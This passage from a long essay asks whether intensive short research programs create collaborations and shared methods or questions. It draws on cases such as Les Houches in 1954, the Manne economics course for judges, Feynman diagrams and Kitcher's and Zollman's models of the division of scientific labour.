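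The effects of short events shouldn't simply be multiplied to estimate those of a longer program. If the 120 possible pairs in a class of 16 collaborated at the same rate as the Harvard pairs who shared a room, a yearly course would produce about one joint application every three years. A program with several collaborations in each class must therefore be doing something more, or admitting people who were already much more likely to work together.

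Organisers may also influence which collaborations form. *Dynamics of social interaction* (Zajdela et al., 2022) presents a mathematical model of how conferences lead to new collaborations. Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money* (2022) reports that scientists were more likely to start working together if they had interacted in assigned sessions, and that whether the conference was in person or virtual made no difference. If that holds for longer programs, living together may matter less than their organisers believe. Research Corporation for Science Advancement (2025), which runs the Scialog conferences, reported that Daniel Abrams, one of the model's creators, was studying how facilitators affect who speaks in discussions and who forms a new collaboration.

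The best available evidence on programs that last for weeks still comes from individual cases, which are convincing only where letters, papers or archives record each link between the program and the later collaboration.

### Les Houches in 1954

The physicist Cécile DeWitt-Morette founded a summer school at Les Houches, in the French Alps, in 1951. It taught recent physics that most European universities did not yet offer. In 1954 it had 30 students, its courses ran through July and August, and its lecturers included Enrico Fermi and Freeman Dyson. *The Summer of 1954 and Paths to the Institut Laue-Langevin* (Worcester, Faraone and Zaccai, 2017) traces a connection from that summer to the institute, an international centre for neutron research that France and Germany began planning in 1964 and built in nearby Grenoble.

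Physicists fire neutrons at a material and work out from how they scatter where its atoms are and how they move. Several links between the school and this research are well documented:

- One of the students, Bernard Jacrot, had recently begun neutron research at Saclay, near Paris. He later became the Grenoble institute's first French director.
- One of the lecturers, Léon van Hove, brought the manuscripts of two important papers on the theory of neutron scattering. They are still in the school's archives. On 8 July he also borrowed a book on neutrons from its shelves.
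- Jacrot later wrote that the personal contact made that summer between van Hove and the Saclay group had been important. Albert Messiah, a theorist at Saclay, remembered it the same way.
- Pierre-Gilles de Gennes, who joined Saclay in 1955, thanked van Hove in his thesis for advice and discussions there. De Gennes had attended the school too, but in 1953.

What van Hove taught is less certain. The school's brochure lists his subject as quantum mechanics, but Messiah recalled a course on neutron scattering that "exactly fitted Jacrot's needs". Another lecturer, Roy Glauber, described it in a report written just after the school as "advanced approaches to quantum mechanics", which could describe either. Worcester and colleagues favour Messiah's version but admit that it is hard to establish how much anyone discussed neutron scattering that summer. The surviving notes that Jacrot helped take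 are from someone else's lectures, on the forces between particles in the atomic nucleus.

The link from there to Grenoble is an inference that assumes van Hove's advice strengthened the work at Saclay, and that this work helped make the institute possible ten years later. Both assumptions are plausible, but Saclay already had a reactor and a neutron group, and van Hove's papers were about to appear in a leading journal. The group would probably have read them within months and could have written to him. The school may have made a modest contribution by saving some time and making a long working relationship easier to start.

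Worcester and colleagues also started with a successful institute and looked back for its origins. Most of the teaching in 1954 was about high-energy physics, and many of the students made their careers in that field. A historian of high-energy physics could write a quite different history starting from the same summer.

### Ten years of a synthetic biology course

Cold Spring Harbor, where Delbrück taught the phage course, has offered a summer course in synthetic biology since 2013. Synthetic biologists design and build genetic systems that make cells do new things. Each year, 16 students spend the first week learning techniques. In the second week, they join two three-day projects that the instructors bring from their own laboratories. *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course* (2024), by Haynes, Andrews and colleagues, who have taught on the course, describes what became of the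 143 people who took it up to 2023.

Several pieces of research came directly from the classroom. Work in the first year showed how quickly certain circuits made only of RNA respond, and led to a paper. A topic from 2015 led a student to develop a new diagnostic sensor, and a later paper describes using it to detect contaminants in water. Two instructors, Vincent Noireaux and Chase Beisel, combined CRISPR gene editing with a method for running genes outside living cells and, with colleagues, published the first report of this combination. These links are stronger than those at Les Houches because the course produced the data or the idea, rather than only introducing people who might have met elsewhere.

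Noireaux and Beisel were instructors, though, so a count of what students did next would not include their collaboration. The instructors come from 15 institutions and have to plan experiments together, so the course may create working relationships among them at least as reliably as among students.

The career figures are harder to interpret. Of the 143 students, 43 took jobs in industrial biotechnology and 16 became university faculty. Most stayed in work related to synthetic biology. But more than half were doctoral students when they attended, and many would soon have been looking for jobs anyway. The instructors also prefer applicants who are well into their training and careers. Haynes and colleagues acknowledge that so many may have stayed because they were already interested in the subject, and they give no figures for similar people who did not attend. The phage course's retention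 figures have the same weakness.

Instructors could easily add a lottery to a course like this. They could admit the applicants they clearly want, reject those they clearly don't, draw lots among the rest, and follow those who won and lost the draw for five years. Because the course has so few places, they would need to combine results from many years or many courses to detect anything but a large effect.

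### What happens to a whole field

There is good evidence that even brief meetings affect who works with whom, and in one randomised trial a short program improved careers. Programs of several weeks likely have the same kinds of effects, and probably larger ones, but nobody has measured them with a comparable design. The evidence that meetings increase the total amount of collaboration is much weaker, because people who miss one meeting seem to find partners elsewhere.

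People in a new field may find it harder to replace a missed meeting with other contacts. A political scientist who missed the New Orleans conference still had colleagues in their own department and another large conference the following spring. In 1945, someone who wanted to learn phage techniques had very few other places to go. A program might therefore add more to a young field than these studies suggest, since they all took place in established fields.

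A program can also help individuals without helping their field. The top 50 economics departments have a limited number of permanent posts, so a woman who won one after the workshop may have displaced another good economist. Conversely, a program can help people who never attended. A student who learns plaque counting from a graduate of the phage course benefits from the course, but a study comparing the two would count the student as unaffected by it.

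To learn whether programs help create fields, researchers would have to compare whole research topics, some with a program and some without. Even if a program doubled a topic's chance of becoming a field from 5 to 10 per cent, an experiment would need about 430 topics in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. No funder has that many new topics to choose from, or could easily wait decades to see which became fields.

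## Do short programs make researchers think alike?

A course that affects who works with whom may also affect what its participants think is worth working on. They may come to agree on methods, including techniques and standards of evidence, or on which questions matter. Shared methods let phage researchers in different cities compare their measurements. Agreement on questions is riskier for a young field, because everyone may neglect the same problem. Researchers can share methods and still disagree about questions, so evidence of one kind of agreement isn't necessarily evidence of the other.

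### How taste passes from teacher to student

Students pick up taste partly from worked examples. A teacher who takes a class through one good experiment also shows them, often unintentionally, how large an effect should be, how often to repeat a measurement and when to stop. If every example in a course has the same form, students may conclude that problems that don't fit it are not ready to study.

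Feedback matters more once students propose work of their own. Suppose a student brings a supervisor three ideas. The supervisor calls one dull, says another would take five years, and thinks the third deserves a week's trial. The student learns about those three ideas and also starts to guess what the supervisor would say about the next one. After two months of this, the student may discard a "dull" idea before mentioning it to anyone. This is hard to study afterwards because nobody records the ideas that students discard this way.

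Groups also learn a common standard for results, because everyone in the room hears which findings the teacher doubts, as Delbrück's students did.

Some of what students learn is very hard to write down. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge (Collins 2001, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*). The sociologist Harry Collins illustrated the idea with school algebra in *The TEA Set* (1974). A teacher can state the rules for solving an equation in a few lessons, but the pupil must also know that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in print, that it keeps its value throughout one problem, and that it may have a different value in the next. No list of such rules would ever be complete, and pupils learn them by doing algebra with people who correct them. Knowing which research problems are worth a year's work may be similar.

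A program can also end up with like-minded participants through a selection effect, if it admits people who already share its teachers' taste.

### Copying a laser

Collins tested how well written instructions could pass on a new skill by tracking how a type of laser spread from one laboratory to another. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which worked with carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. No other group had made a gas laser work above about half that pressure, because the electric current tended to jump through the gas as a spark instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians used pulses of current too short for a spark to form and sent them across the tube rather than along it.

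In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. He could easily tell whether a laboratory had acquired the skill by whether its laser worked.

Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people who had already built a working one, or had exchanged staff with them. Two people told Collins that they had tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

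The experts didn't always know what mattered, which is the best evidence that some of the knowledge was tacit. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to cut them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One builder told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked.

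Secrecy also explains some of the failures. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory said a published article contained "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". So a laboratory that failed to build the laser from articles may have lacked a skill that couldn't be written down, or just a fact that had been left out. Collins's interviews can't fully distinguish between these explanations. He also warned that the case suited his argument unusually well, because the laser was so new that nobody had learned to build one as a student.

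A later example suggests the problem can last much longer. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy, about 20 years before anyone in the West managed to repeat it in 1999. Collins blames at least some of the delay on the failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

If people learn skills mainly through personal contact, a few weeks of shared work can teach them things that a textbook cannot. But the laser builders learned a common skill without coming to think alike. Laboratories used different electrode designs, and each argued for its own. Two laboratories of the same American company copied quite different versions, each for its own reasons. Some builders hoped to improve the laser, while others only needed its beam for experiments on other subjects.

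### Two weeks of economics for judges

The closest measurement of a short course changing professional judgment comes from American courts. In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne started an economics course for US federal judges. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compares what the judges wrote and decided before and after they attended.

The course lasted three weeks in its early years and never less than two. One early class of 19 judges studied six days a week, starting at nine in the morning and sometimes finishing after ten at night. The organisers paid all the judges' expenses at a beachside hotel, with money from large companies and conservative foundations. Forty per cent of federal judges had attended by 1990.

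Manne's subject was law and economics, which evaluates legal rules by their costs and benefits. Suppose a fence would prevent an accident that has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would cost the victim $50,000, an expected loss of $500. On this approach, a landowner who doesn't put up the fence is careless if it costs $300 but not if it costs $800. The economist Armen Alchian, who taught on the course, said he was trying "to change your view of the world".

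Most lecturers were eminent, and not all shared Manne's politics. But George Priest, who often taught there, recalled that Manne gave the liberal economists harmless topics, such as supply and demand.

#### How the study dealt with self-selection

Judges chose whether to apply, and those who did may already have been drawn to economics or to conservative ideas. Ash and colleagues therefore left out judges who never attended. They compared how each judge changed after the course with how other judges on the same court, who attended in other years, changed over the same period. This removes any fixed difference between judges, such as party or temperament. Courts assign most cases at random, so the changes are unlikely to reflect a different mix of cases.

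The comparison is fair only if the timing of attendance had little to do with how a judge's views were already changing. The admission rules helped, because Manne accepted judges in the order they applied, and from 1977 until the late 1980s there were more applicants than places, so late applicants had to wait for another session. Republican appointees were slightly more likely to attend, but the party of the appointing president did not predict which year they went. Still, the order of applications was not random, since a judge who had just become enthusiastic about free markets might have applied sooner than one who had not.

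#### What changed

Ash and colleagues measured three things:

- **Language.** They scored each appeal court opinion by how close its vocabulary was to a list of economic terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". In the six years after attending, judges' scores were about a third of a standard deviation higher than they would otherwise have been. Before 1987, when the ideas were newer to judges, the increase was nearly half a standard deviation.
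- **Votes on regulation.** Appeal court judges became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. The margin of error is wide, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 29 points.
- **Prison sentences.** Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, with a plausible range from about 1 to 12 points. They did so in about 44 per cent of all the cases in the data.

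The sentencing result is the most interesting for the question of taste, because the course gave criminal law little attention. If the estimate is right, the judges took a general way of thinking from the lectures and applied it to cases the lectures hadn't covered. In law and economics, a severe punishment can make up for a low chance of being caught, which would explain the direction of the change. The effect was larger for other crimes (8 points) than for drug crimes (5 points). Ash and colleagues connect this difference to lecturers such as Milton Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs, but the 3-point gap is well within the margin of error and may be chance.

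All three results have weaknesses. The language effect disappears over the long run, but the method measures lasting effects poorly because the comparison judges later took the course themselves. The effect also disappears when attendees are compared with judges who never attended. Ash and colleagues think those judges were learning economics from other sources, in which case the course mainly brought forward a change that was coming anyway. In some versions of the regulation analysis, judges appear to have already been moving towards voting against the agencies in the three years before they attended. The sentencing data show no obvious earlier shift, but a stricter test could not rule one out.

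The two weeks also may not have caused everything that followed. Manne's centre often sent former participants reading material and invited them to more events, and some judges took its advanced courses. It would be similarly hard to separate the effects of a modern fellowship from those of its alumni network.

#### Moving together and becoming more alike

A course can shift the average view of its participants without making them more alike. If every judge in a class moves the same distance in the same direction, they differ from one another as much as before. Attendance can also make the profession as a whole more varied. If two halves of the profession start out alike, and one half takes the course and moves a third of a standard deviation in the same direction while the other half doesn't move, the variance of the whole group rises by ½ × ½ × (⅓)², or about 3 per cent. For the course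 to make its participants more alike, those who began furthest from the teachers' position would have to move the most. Ash and colleagues report changes in averages, so their results don't show whether this happened.

The account of one participant, Judge Robert Carter, suggests that he adopted the economists' method of reasoning but kept his own view of what was worth paying for. He called himself a social progressive and described the economists' views on race and social policy as "Neanderthal", but he credited the course with teaching him to weigh the cost of a social good against what it would achieve.

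### How judges differ from scientists

The biggest difference is that judges do not choose their cases. The Manne study can therefore show a change in how people answer questions, but hardly any change in how they choose which questions to work on, which is much of research taste.

Scientists are also more likely than judges to discover that something they were taught is wrong. If a technique produces wrong numbers, other measurements will often conflict with them. A judge who adopts a mistaken theory of deterrence may never find out, since nobody reruns the case with a different sentence. By this reasoning, a short course should have a less lasting influence on scientists than on judges, at least on matters that experiments can settle. Scientists in a young field with few agreed tests may not have this protection.

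Other differences suggest the opposite. Federal judges have jobs for life and did not depend on Manne's lecturers. A young researcher may need a reference, a job or a co-author from the person who teaches the course, and so has a strong reason to like what the teacher likes. The judges were also experienced professionals who returned to courts full of colleagues without the training, while a newcomer to a small field may go on to work mostly with former participants.

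The effect on scientists could therefore be larger or smaller. The study is useful mainly because it shows that a couple of weeks may be enough to change how experienced people make important decisions.

### Feynman diagrams and their many uses

The spread of a new tool through physics after the Second World War gives a better idea of what happens among scientists. In 1948 physicists had a theory of how electrons interact with light, called quantum electrodynamics, but they could hardly calculate with it. In this theory two electrons repel each other by exchanging particles of light, or photons. They may exchange one or more photons, and a physicist has to add up the contributions of every possibility. Each extra photon makes the contribution about 137 times smaller, so the first few contributions should be enough. But even those took pages of algebra, in which it was easy to lose a term,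 and many of them came out infinite.

Richard Feynman's solution was to draw a small diagram for each possibility and translate each part into mathematics. Two electrons can exchange two photons in nine ways, for example, and a physicist who draws them can see whether one is missing. Kaiser writes in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* that the 28 theorists who heard Feynman explain this at a private meeting in Pennsylvania were baffled. Even Hans Bethe, a leading expert on the theory who worked with Feynman at Cornell, needed repeated coaching.

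The young physicist Freeman Dyson did most to spread the diagrams. He had talked with Feynman for months, including on a long drive across the country. He then attended a summer school at the University of Michigan, where Julian Schwinger lectured on a rival method, and talked with him at length too. By September 1948 Dyson was the only person who had worked through both methods with their inventors. He soon proved that they were equivalent and wrote rules for using the diagrams. The summer school gave Dyson half of what he needed to explain Feynman's method, although it was not meant to spread that method.

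That autumn Dyson joined eleven other junior theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Their building wasn't finished, so they shared one office, and he taught the others to calculate with diagrams. They stayed for about two years, much longer than a short research program, but the first months resembled one. When they left for jobs elsewhere, they taught the diagrams to their own students. Kaiser looked at the articles that used the diagrams in the main American physics journal between 1949 and 1954, and traced more than four-fifths of them to this group and the people they trained. More than 80 per cent of the 114 authors were still graduate students or postdoctoral researchers when they began using the diagrams, and older physicists mostly did not take them up.

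Personal contact mattered even after Dyson had published his instructions. One member of the Princeton group told a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his dissertation topic or leave the university, because nobody there could teach him the method. A few Soviet physicists learned the diagrams from print alone and became competent at one kind of calculation, but they did not pick up the more improvised uses that spread among people who met in person.

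#### The same tool for different questions

Learning a method from one small group did not lead these physicists to ask the same questions or do much the same work. Fewer than a fifth of the articles used the diagrams for the long calculations that Dyson had taught at Princeton. More than half dealt with the particles in atomic nuclei, where the original method failed. The force between nuclear particles is so strong that each further exchange multiplies the contribution by somewhere between 7 and 57, so the sum never converges. Feynman warned a colleague not to believe any such calculation that used his diagrams.

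Physicists found other uses for Feynman diagrams. Some drew them as pictures of collisions and used them to keep track of the new particles coming out of accelerators. Others counted the strong and weak links in each diagram to judge which of two effects would be larger, without calculating either. Students at Columbia still learned Dyson's rules, while Geoffrey Chew's group in Berkeley wanted to discard the theory behind the diagrams and build a new one from the diagrams alone.

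This is good evidence that a shared technique can support very different agendas. But over the years of a doctorate, students within each department drew diagrams that looked more and more like one another's and less like those from elsewhere. Their supervisors decided which problems were worth studying and trained them for those. Physics as a whole stayed varied because there were several departments. If Dyson's colleagues had all gone to one university, the same teaching could have led to much less variety.

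Agreement on method can also gradually become agreement on questions, because people who know one technique well tend to look for problems where they can use it. Physicists kept using the diagrams on nuclear problems for more than 20 years before anyone had a theory that justified those calculations. The Nobel laureate Philip Anderson later wondered whether he and his colleagues had been "brainwashed by Feynman". The effect seems to have been modest in this case, since the diagrams proved so adaptable. The standard viruses of phage research were much less adaptable, because researchers could not make them lie dormant.

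### Evidence from concentrated fields

Two large studies of biomedical research examined what happens when a few people dominate a subject. Neither covered courses, but they show what harm might follow if courses made researchers think alike.

*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) checked 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes, for example by making a gene less active, against a separate set of large-scale experiments. Claims from a single article held up 19 per cent more often than expected, and claims from several articles held up 45.5 per cent more often.

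They then took the 2,493 claims with at least two published findings and looked at who had produced the support. Claims from centralised communities, in which the same prolific authors appeared on many of the articles and used similar methods, were less likely to hold up than claims from more independent teams with more varied methods. A likely reason is that people who share a method also share its errors, so five articles that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

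The pattern could also arise because independent laboratories may prefer to work on effects that are strong and appear under many conditions, which would hold up better whoever studied them. Danchev and colleagues also measured overlapping authors and similar methods, not shared training. Two former participants who run separate laboratories would look independent if they never wrote together, even if they had learned their habits from the same teacher. And because the study concerns whether claims are right, it does not show whether a community overlooked a more important question.

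In their 2019 study *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared areas of the life sciences where a leading researcher had died unexpectedly early with similar areas whose leaders lived. After the deaths, the researchers' collaborators published less in the area, while people who had never worked with them published more. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and an unusually large share of their articles became highly cited. It seems that outsiders with good ideas had been staying away while the leaders were alive.

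An early death is close to random, so it is reasonable to think that the leader's presence had discouraged outsiders. But a leading scientist can discourage outsiders in many ways that don't involve training, such as reviewing grants and articles or just being a formidable competitor. The timing suggests that training was not the main barrier, because outsiders came in after the leader died even though the former students were still there with the taste they had learned. For short programs, the finding suggests that who controls money and publication afterwards may matter at least as much as what people learned on the course.

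### Methods spread more reliably than questions

Plaque counting, lasers and Feynman diagrams provide strong evidence that intensive contact spreads methods. In the last two cases, people without such contact struggled even when they had written instructions. The Manne study is weaker evidence that a course can spread a way of reasoning as well as a manual skill.

There is much less evidence that a program of a few weeks can make people agree on which questions matter. The laser builders and the physicists went on to different problems, and the judges could not choose their cases. Where researchers did come to share questions, as in the physics departments, they had spent years with a supervisor who could also influence their careers. A short program might have a similar effect if its participants move straight into jobs with their mentors, or if no other group can teach newcomers anything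 different, but the program would then be only part of the cause.

Measuring this directly would not be difficult. On the first day, organisers could ask participants to rank 20 short project proposals by importance and, separately, to choose the best method for each of several fixed questions. Participants would repeat both exercises with new but comparable material at the end of the program and again two years later, since an effect may fade as the judges' language did. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would do the same exercises. If participants' rankings became more similar to one another and the other applicants' did not, the program would probably have made participants' views of what matters more alike. If only their choices of method converged, it would have taught them a common technique without bringing their priorities closer together.

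Organisers should also compare participants who had different mentors. Suppose the average correlation between two participants' rankings rises from 0.2 to 0.6 for pairs who share a mentor and stays at 0.2 for other pairs. Participants with the same mentor would then have become much more alike, but the program as a whole would still contain as many points of view as it had mentors who disagreed.

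## When early agreement harms a field and what corrects it

Mentors who disagree can keep a field varied, but a young field may have too few researchers to support much variety. If they split into five groups with different methods, each group may be too small to make progress. One large group can move faster, but if its method is wrong, there may be nobody left to point that out. Philosophers have tried to work out which risk is greater, first by argument and later with formulas and computer simulations.

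### Kuhn's case for agreement

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn made the best-known case for agreement in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that a mature science depends on a paradigm, an admired piece of work that researchers use as a model for their own. Before physicists shared a paradigm for light, anyone writing about optics had to start from the foundations and defend a view of what light was. Once physicists agreed, they could leave the foundations to textbooks and study narrow problems in much more depth.

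Kuhn also thought that agreement helps researchers find their own mistakes, because people who know exactly what to expect notice when something else happens. In 1945, for instance, Delbrück noticed the exceptions in mixed infections only because he already knew what normally happened. But this works only for exceptions that the agreed methods can reveal, and the group could see no sign of lysogeny in the T phages, however well it knew them.

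In a 1977 essay, Kuhn pointed out that scientists who share values such as accuracy and simplicity still weigh them differently, and he thought this was useful. If they all followed the same rule, they might all adopt a new theory before anyone had tested it properly, or all reject it before anyone could improve it.

### Kitcher's division of labour

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) credits that essay with posing the problem and formulates the problem mathematically. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so each chemist chooses X-rays. If X-rays fail on this molecule, nobody finds the structure, even though each chemist made a sensible choice.

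Suppose there are N chemists, of whom n use X-rays and the rest build models. Kitcher writes p₁(n) for the chance that n people succeed with X-rays, and p₂(N − n) for the chance that the others succeed with models. He assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed. The community's chance of finding the structure is then

p₁(n) + p₂(N − n)

and the best division of labour is the one that makes this sum as large as possible.

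In one version of the model, each extra person on a method helps a little less than the last. Suppose X-rays would have a 60 per cent chance of success with unlimited staff and models would have 30 per cent, and each person who joins a method closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to that limit. If all 20 chemists use X-rays, their chance of success is 52 per cent. If seven of them build models instead, it rises to 59 per cent, because those seven add more to models than they were adding to X-rays. With the same numbers, though, a community of seven or fewer should put everyone on X-rays.

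In Kitcher's other version, a method makes little progress until enough people work on it. If one method could make use of the whole community, everyone should work on the better one. This supports what the phage group did, because only eight people came to its first annual meeting, and dividing them among several kinds of virus would probably have left too few working on each.

Kitcher also suggests that ambition can help a community divide its labour. Suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. A chemist may then do better with a less promising method that fewer people use. Two of the 20 would move to models, raising the community's chance of success from 52 to about 56 per cent. This is below the best possible 59 per cent, but none of them had to act for the good of the community.

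Ambition won't draw scientists to a neglected method that needs many people to make progress, because one person who switches alone gains nothing. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director could solve this by switching and taking the whole laboratory along. By the same reasoning, a short program that trains a dozen people in such a method could get it started when no single newcomer could. Programs can therefore widen or narrow the range of methods in a field, depending on which ones they teach.

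Kitcher's historical examples are people who stayed with unpopular theories. By the 1790s nearly all chemists had given up the idea that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, but Joseph Priestley kept defending it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory that they move. Kitcher thinks that both communities were better off for having a stubborn minority. Although Priestley was wrong, a community has to tolerate some people like him if it wants to keep people like du Toit, who was right.

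The formula assumes that researchers can judge how promising each method is. Kitcher replies that they already make rough judgments of this, for instance when they say that too many people are using a method. That is reasonable for an established science, but in a new field people may have no idea whether the figures are 60 and 30 per cent or the reverse. The formula also cannot allocate anyone to a method that nobody has thought of.

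### Zollman's networks

Kitcher's chemists know how good their methods are. For Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), researchers have to find out by trying them, and the question is how much they should tell one another. He begins with an example:

1. Four medical researchers are considering a new treatment. They already know how well the old one works. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent.
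2. Each uses the treatment that seems better, so only the last two test the new one.
3. The new treatment really is better, but both get a discouraging result. Results like these occur 40 per cent of the time with a better treatment and 60 per cent of the time with a worse one.
4. All four hear both results and revise their opinions. Each result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 40/60, or two-thirds. The most optimistic researcher started with odds of 66 to 34, or about 1.94. Two results reduce them to 0.86, which is a 46 per cent chance.
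5. Nobody now thinks that the new treatment is better, so nobody uses it. The old treatment provides no information about the new one, so nothing happens to change their minds.

The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other's result, she would still have put the treatment's chances at about 56 per cent and run another test, which might have rescued the treatment.

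Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers who started with random opinions. In one arrangement, they formed a ring and each heard only from their two neighbours. In another, one member of the ring was also in touch with everyone else. In the third, everyone heard from everyone. Each simulation ended when all the researchers had gone back to the old method or all were almost certain the new one was better. Over 10,000 runs for each arrangement, the ring was the most likely to settle on the better method and the fully connected group was the least likely. But when the fully connected group did succeed, it was much faster.

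He found the same pattern when he tried every possible network of three to six people. Unlucky results spread quickly in a connected group. After a disappointing round, about four times as many people changed methods in the fully connected six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still testing the new method, that person was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round in the fully connected network.

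### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows what a group gains and loses by deciding separately. A new method succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and everyone knows that the old one succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If a group tries the new method ten times and drops it when fewer than half the trials succeed, it has about a 17 per cent chance of dropping the better method.

Five groups could all follow the first group's result, decide separately on ten trials each, or pool all 50 trials before anyone decides. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the new method were worse than the old one, succeeding only 40 per cent of the time.

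| How the groups decide | All drop the better method | At least one drops the better method | At least one keeps a worse method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow one group's 10 trials | 17% | 17% | 37% |
| Each decides on its own 10 trials | 0.01% | 60% | 90% |
| All decide on 50 pooled trials | 6% | 6% | 10% |

Separate decisions make it almost certain that somebody keeps the better method, since all five groups would have to be unlucky at once for it to be lost. But there is a 60 per cent chance that at least one group makes the wrong choice, and if the methods are medical treatments, that group's patients will get the worse one. Separate decisions also preserve bad methods just as well as good ones, so if the new method is worse, some group will probably go on using it.

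Pooling is clearly better than following one group, although everyone agrees in both cases. The danger in the first row comes from agreeing after only ten trials. If the five groups each ran 40 trials and pooled all 200 before deciding, the chance of dropping the better method would fall to about 0.2 per cent. They would have to wait four times as long and keep testing a method that might look bad for much of that time.

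They could also decide separately at first and pool their results later. On average, about four of the five groups would still be using the better method after their first ten trials. This disagreement would be useful because it would be temporary, as the four groups would soon have enough new results to win back the fifth.

All these figures depend on the trials being independent. Danchev and colleagues' work on drug claims suggests that research groups can share a mistake. If the five groups here do, 50 trials may provide little more evidence than ten.

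### When less communication helps

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that Zollman's result holds only when learning is difficult. Zollman's simulations compared methods that succeeded 50 and 50.1 per cent of the time, a difference that is easy to miss even with 1,000 trials per round. Rosenstock and colleagues kept his ten researchers and 1,000 trials but made the new method better. When it succeeded 51 per cent of the time, researchers in a ring were less than two percentage points more likely to settle on it than a fully connected group. At 52.5 per cent, the ring had no advantage.

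The ring's advantage in accuracy also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group chose correctly 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The ring chose correctly every time but took 1,977 rounds, and few scientists would wait about a hundred times as long to remove a less than one per cent chance of error.

The worked example depends on the same conditions. The gap between its two methods is large, but it uses only ten trials. With 1,000 trials, a single group would drop the better method less than once in a billion attempts, so it would hardly matter whether the other groups followed it.

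In these models, less communication helps when there are few researchers, little data and methods that are hard to tell apart. New fields often meet all three conditions. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd for people with too little data to stop sharing it. They would prefer that researchers keep testing both methods even when one looks worse, or that the field have a rule about how much evidence it needs before rejecting a method. Both remedies let everyone use all the data. Rosenstock and colleagues are also cautious about applying these models to real scientists, because nobody knows which simulation a given field resembles.

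Later work largely agrees that the value of variety depends on how difficult the problem is. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, concludes that variety helps groups with difficult problems but does little for those with easy ones. In several of the experiments he reviews, groups searched for the best of many options. They sometimes did better when members saw less of one another's results, because they tried a wider range of options. He warns that some ways of preserving variety can also split a community into camps that stop trusting each other.

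Many mechanisms can keep a group exploring different options for a while. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists personal inertia, errors in communication and sparse networks. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups did better when each member copied a randomly chosen solution that beat their own than when everyone copied the best one available. But mechanisms that create variety can also make a field too slow to agree on a theory that works, which *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* counts among their harms.

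### The trouble with the ulcer example

Philosophers have often cited research on stomach ulcers to show that Zollman's problem is real. In 1954 an American gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. According to the usual story, this widely read study persuaded researchers to give up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium that causes most ulcers, which Palmer's staining method could not show. They later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

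Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched English-language medical articles from 1943 to 1953 to check whether anyone had been working on the idea before Palmer. One search for work on bacteria found ten articles among more than 2,500 on peptic ulcers, and most of those ten were about something else, such as infections after an ulcer had burst. Researchers seem to have abandoned the idea at least ten years before the study that supposedly ended it. The search covered only one database and one language, so work published elsewhere may have continued longer.

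The earlier history suggests several other reasons for the neglect. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and other laboratories could not repeat their results. One of them, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection started in places such as the teeth and tonsils, and recommended removing them. Meanwhile, surgeons had found that cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid helped many patients. In 1940 two researchers, Freedberg and Barron, found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned about the stain that Palmer later used, but hardly anyone followed up their work.

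The ulcer case is still a good example of a field neglecting a correct idea for decades. But telling researchers less about one another's results would not have helped, since Palmer's study came too late to have caused the neglect. Paying a few people to keep studying bacteria while most worked on acid might have helped, in line with Kitcher's argument.

Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example of the effect Zollman described, because when scientists get a surprising negative result, some of them usually object, and the field splits instead of abandoning the idea. This happened on a small scale when Luria failed to find mating in strain B, and Novick and Szilard then repeated Lederberg's experiment successfully.

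### A rival course at Pacific Grove

The researchers in these simulations have heard different things, but they all interpret evidence in the same way. Real researchers may also differ because they had different teachers. While the phage course was running, a biologist who wanted to learn about microbes could instead take a very different course on the other side of the United States.

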